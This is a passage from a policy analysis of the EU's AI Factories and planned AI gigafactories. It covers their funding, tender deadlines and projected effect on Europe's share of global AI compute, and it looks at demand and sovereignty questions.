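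The Commission's monitoring plan could make this easier to see. The Commission plans to measure AI-optimised compute and expects to switch from megawatts to FLOPs. That would help if officials report AI chips separately and state the numerical precision behind the FLOPs figures.

### Did the low share justify the programmes?

The dates don't support the idea that the EU launched its programmes in response to discovering how little AI compute it had.

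| Date | Policy step | Share published at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | | SemiAnalysis, as cited by Groupe d'études géopolitiques: Europe has 4–5% of AI compute |
| June 2024 | AI Factories receive their legal basis | |
| September 2024 | Draghi report | EU providers have under 16% of the European cloud market |
| February 2025 | InvestAI | Groupe d'études géopolitiques: 4–5% of AI compute, 18% of data centre capacity |
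| 9 April 2025 | AI Continent Action Plan | None for data centres or AI compute |
| Later in April 2025 | | Pilz and colleagues: the EU has just under 5% of listed AI compute |
| July 2025 | Gigafactory proposal | |
| June 2026 | Proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act | European Commission: 20% of data centre capacity |
| September 2026 | | Draghi: under 5% of AI compute |

The figure from Pilz and colleagues can't have prompted the decisions to set up the AI Factories and InvestAI. The AI Factories had their legal basis ten months before the paper came out, and von der Leyen announced InvestAI two months before it.

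The SemiAnalysis estimate is older, so officials could have known in 2024 that Europe's share was only a few percent, and some may well have known. But the Commission based its public arguments on supercomputer rankings, the needs of start-ups and the number of chips a large training run requires.

The Cloud and AI Development Act is the only one of these programmes that Epoch AI's figures came early enough to influence, since the Commission received them during the consultation. The Commission still based its published comparison on all data centres. Draghi cited Europe's low share of global AI compute when he called for more European data centres in September 2026, but by then all of these programmes were already under way or before the legislators.

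## Whether the planned sites would raise Europe's share

If companies build all seven planned AI gigafactories at the minimum size, the sites will have 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5% of the world's AI compute today, but it will probably be 0.2% or less by the time the sites are complete. Whether Europe's share rises or falls will depend almost entirely on what private companies build.

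### What the EU plans to build

The AI Factories are the smaller of the EU's public AI sites. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 19 of them in 16 countries, plus 13 "antennas" that give users elsewhere remote access, for a total investment of €2.6 billion. The most powerful one now running is JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

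The gigafactories are still at the tender stage. EuroHPC opened the call on 30 July 2026 for up to four medium-sized and three large sites, each to be built in two phases.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, phase 1 (minimum) | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents, phase 2 (minimum) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Power for IT, phase 2 (minimum) | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
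| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, phase 2 (maximum) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

The seven planned gigafactories would need at least 600,000 H100-equivalents in total. EuroHPC JU sets the minimum at 100,000 H100-equivalents for each of the three large sites and 75,000 for each of the other four. Epoch AI counts a chip of Nvidia's GB200 generation as about 2.5 H100s, so a consortium could meet the requirement for a large site with about 40,000 of them. Press reports often give the minimum as 100,000 chips per site, including the Associated Press story *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (ABC News, 2026) and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). If those were all GB200-generation chips, the seven sites would add about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, three times the actual minimum.

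Consortia may build more than the minimum, and the power requirement would allow them to. EuroHPC JU also awards points for scale. For phase 1, it expects medium sites to need 15–30 MW and large ones 20–50 MW, which works out to 800–2,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At those rates, 930 MW could run 740,000 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, so 1.8 million is possible, but only near the top of the range.

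### How much of the money is committed

The announced funding for the gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €10 billion is public and at least €20 billion private. Only €1 billion of EU money is firm. It covers phase 1 and comes from the current long-term budget, which ends in 2027. The €4 billion for phase 2 depends on the next budget, which the EU has not yet adopted.

The participating states have to match every EU contribution, so they provide the other €5 billion of public money. Eighteen states have signed the procurement agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports up to €200 million for a site at Sines, on the Portuguese coast.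 But in November some states still hadn't completed their budget procedures.

The €20 billion of private money is only hoped for, but it is consistent with the expected costs. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion, or €28–35 billion for all seven.

Companies will also have to pay for construction before they receive any public money. EU law allowed direct contributions to the cost of the computers, but EuroHPC chose to buy computing time instead, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. Payments start only after a site passes a technical audit, and run for five years. A guaranteed customer should make borrowing easier, but it doesn't provide the initial capital.

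The EU can contribute at most 17% of what a consortium spends on IT. A large site would need to spend €5.9 billion on IT to receive the full €1 billion. A site that costs €5 billion in total could receive at most €850 million, even if it spent the entire amount on IT. The EU may therefore spend less than the table suggests, unless the large sites cost considerably more than €5 billion each.

It is unclear whether the plan has grown or shrunk since von der Leyen announced €20 billion for gigafactories under InvestAI in February 2025. The European Commission describes that sum as money to be "mobilised" from private investors, the EU, the European Investment Bank and national budgets. By that measure, the plan has grown to €30 billion. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* treats the €20 billion as the Commission's own intended investment, which has since fallen to €10 billion.

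### Delays and bids

EuroHPC set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for AI gigafactory bids. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids means little, because the original deadline was three weeks away and companies have few reasons to submit such a complex bid early.

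Two more extensions followed. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that states could finish their budget procedures. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), anyone who had already bid for either size had to resubmit. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), a Europa Press story, reported that the deadline for large sites had moved to 30 December. Both parts of the call are still open in early December, and there seems to be no public count of bids.

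Some bidders are known. Spain is preparing a bid for a large site with Catalonia, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. In the Czech Republic, the infrastructure company České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a data centre it is building near Prague. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech project, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional.

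The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and see construction start that year. Before the delays, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) said the sites would be operational in mid-2028. Consortia have up to 18 months from signature to complete phase 1, so a contract signed in mid-2027 would give them until the end of 2028. Phase 2 can take another 12 months once the money is available. The full 600,000 H100-equivalents are therefore unlikely to be running before 2029.

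### What the gigafactories would do to the share

The effect on the share depends on what everyone else builds in the meantime:

new share = (Europe now + Europe's additions) ÷ (world now + the world's additions)

Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents today, in the middle of the range estimated earlier, and the EU has 4% of them, or 1.6 million. If the gigafactories opened tomorrow at their minimum size, the EU would have 2.2 million out of 40.6 million, and its share would rise to 5.4%.

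But the gigafactories won't open immediately, and Epoch AI's recent data suggest that the world's total AI compute is growing 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year. The table shows what the gigafactories' share of that total would be if growth continues at 2.5-fold a year or slows to twofold.

| Date and annual growth | World total | Phase 1 minimum (220,000) | Phase 2 minimum (600,000) | High case (1.8 million) |
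|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 40 million | 0.55% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| End of 2028, doubling | 160 million | 0.14% | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| End of 2028, 2.5-fold | 250 million | 0.09% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| End of 2029, doubling | 320 million | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.6% |
| End of 2029, 2.5-fold | 625 million | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.3% |

Europe's share rises only if its compute grows by a larger percentage than the world's. If the world total doubles every year, the EU would need 12.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 to keep its 4% share. That is 11.2 million more than it has now, and the gigafactories at minimum size would supply about 5% of the increase. If nobody built anything else in the EU, its share would fall to 0.7%.

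Companies are also building many other AI data centres in Europe. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 GW of them by 2031, and the gigafactories' 930 MW would be less than 5% of that. If the ten largest projects make up more than half of the 21 GW, as they do in AI World's count, they average more than 1 GW each, so cancelling one of them could reduce Europe's future compute by more than cancelling all seven gigafactories.

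### Would they double the EU's computing power?

The Associated Press says the 19 AI Factories deliver "the EU's current computing power" and expects the gigafactories to more than double it. Stan also writes that the gigafactories would more than double the bloc's AI compute.

This is probably true of EuroHPC's own machines. Even if all 19 AI Factories were as powerful as JUPITER, they would have only 456,000 H100-equivalents, and adding 600,000 would more than double that. But 456,000 is less than 30% of the 1.6 million assumed for the whole EU, and the real figure for the AI Factories must be lower. Most of the rest is in private data centres, including one near Paris that the French AI company Mistral runs and the ABC News story mentions. The gigafactories' minimum equals about 38% of all AI compute in the EU today, and that percentage will be much smaller by 2029.

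### Tripling data centre capacity

The Commission's goal of tripling EU data centre capacity in five to seven years sounds more ambitious. It requires capacity to grow 25% a year over five years, or 17% a year over seven.

Whether that would raise the EU's share of all data centre capacity depends on the forecast. The world total grows by about 14% a year until 2030 on the Commission's figures and by 22% on Schaubroeck's. If the EU's capacity grows by 25% a year, its share will rise by 2030 on either forecast. If it grows by 17%, its share will rise from 20% to 22% on the Commission's figures but fall from 15% to 12% on Schaubroeck's.

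The EU's target of tripling capacity is far too low to maintain Europe's share of AI compute. Europe 2031's projection implies that the world's AI capacity will grow about twelvefold between the start of 2026 and 2031. If Europe's AI capacity only tripled over the same period, its share would fall to a quarter of what it is now.

### Should the EU aim for a share?

Shamir and Negele propose setting targets as a percentage of global AI compute. This would avoid the problem because the target would move with the world total, so nobody could mistake ordinary growth for catching up. The Commission's 25% target is also a share, but of all data centres rather than of AI compute.

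A share target has its own problems. Europe's share depends on how much compute other regions have, so the EU could miss the target because American companies overbuilt, or meet it because they went bankrupt. Meeting it could also be extremely expensive. The 15% that Aghion, Vestager and others want by 2030 would be 48 million of the world's 320 million H100-equivalents, or 480 large gigafactories of the minimum size. A rise from 4% to 6% would also be difficult to verify, because existing estimates can hardly distinguish 3% from 7%.

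Europe's share is useful for judging its bargaining power and its dependence on other regions, but less useful for deciding what to build. A start-up that needs 2,000 chips for a month cares about price and waiting time, and both could improve while Europe's share falls.

### Who would use the gigafactories?

Sieker's brief for the think tank Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, argues that the gigafactory plan neglects demand. It proposes building the sites either for a few anchor customers, who would commit to buying much of the capacity, or for many smaller clients.

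The European Commission points to an informal call in 2025 that produced 77 proposals for gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 member states. The proposals are good evidence that companies and regions want to host gigafactories, especially with public support, but not that anyone wants to pay for the computing time. The Commission also argues that European companies and researchers lack access to large-scale computing. That may well be true, but a start-up can lack compute because it lacks money, and a new data centre would help only if its computing time were cheaper.

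The call gives more weight to demand. The EU and the states will act as anchor customers, and bidders have to show commercial interest, for example through letters of intent or contracts. České Radiokomunikace has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts, according to Sedlák. A medium site needs only 15–30 MW in phase 1, so two European customers might fill most of one, but finding enough of them for 120 MW will be harder.

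Open Future, which works on digital policy, points out that the other anchor customers don't have to be European. American cloud companies could rent much of a gigafactory and run their own services there, and those services may be exempt from the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site. The EU wants to depend less on these companies, but some of the sites may not be commercially viable without them.

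EuroHPC JU requires user screening for the entire site, including any capacity that a cloud company rents, and asks bidders for a time-bound plan to attract more European customers. These safeguards may keep out unwanted users, but they don't guarantee that Europeans will use the site. If Europeans don't, the gigafactories will raise the amount of compute located in Europe without doing much to raise the amount that Europeans use.

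### Do they suit the AI that Europe will use?

Building very large sites in advance also assumes that European AI will need them. Open Future argues that the investment will itself steer European developers towards AI that requires computing on this scale.

The Commission originally wanted more than 100,000 advanced chips per site, for training the next generation of models. The minimum for a large gigafactory is now 100,000 H100-equivalents, half of what Colossus had in March 2025, and most of the sites could have less. By 2029, a site of that size is unlikely to be enough to train a model that competes with the best American ones, but it could still be very useful for training smaller models, adapting existing models and running them.

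The EU and the states also seem to expect such uses, judging by the services they plan to buy. Half of the computing time at medium sites, and 40% at large ones, will initially go to ready-to-use AI services, which EuroHPC JU considers particularly relevant for public administrations and small companies. The rest is for platforms on which researchers and developers can train and run their own models. When a public user needs a very large block of chips to train a model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide one.

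These are reasonable things to buy, but many of them don't require 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place. A hospital that wants to run a language model on patient records needs a secure, reliable service, which a much smaller data centre could provide. Large sites may be cheaper per chip, so the choice should depend on cost and on how many users need to train large models.

### Sovereignty with American chips

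The gigafactories will depend on American hardware. El Derecho reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain chips. EuroHPC JU expects a European software stack within four years of a site's opening but only encourages bidders to consider European chips, mainly in phase 2.

The Commission replies that relying on foreign cloud services is worse. In a June report quoted by ABC News, it warned that dependence on large foreign providers exposes data to access from abroad and could interrupt services. EuroHPC therefore requires that an EU-controlled company lead each consortium and that the core operations stay in the EU and under EU law. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories and asks that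 sovereignty be a priority in choosing the winners.

Both sides have a point because they are talking about different risks. If an American cloud company cut off European customers, a European-run gigafactory could keep working with the chips it already had. If the United States stopped exporting chips, the gigafactory could keep running for a while but could not expand or replace its hardware. The European Commission hopes that demand from gigafactories will eventually support European chip production, but that would take much longer than building the sites.

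### What the AI Factories could show

Usage data from the existing AI Factories could settle part of this dispute. *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) reports that all of EuroHPC's operational machines are in the TOP500, but rankings don't show whether the machines are busy or who uses them. EuroHPC should have much of this data, because researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on the machines through calls (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

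The most useful figures would be the percentage of AI chip-hours in use, the waiting time, the number of applications turned down for lack of capacity, and the number of chips each project requested. If companies regularly asked for 10,000 chips and EuroHPC had to refuse, that would be strong evidence for building gigafactories. If the machines were full of projects using 50 chips each, more AI Factories or vouchers for commercial cloud services might be a better use of the money. Idle machines would support Sieker's concern about demand, although a slow application process could also keep users away.

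Even if the AI Factories' machines were fully used, that wouldn't prove that gigafactories can pay for themselves, because people use more computing time when it is free or subsidised. It would help to know how many start-ups buy commercial computing time after using an AI Factory, how much they buy, and whether they buy it from a European provider.
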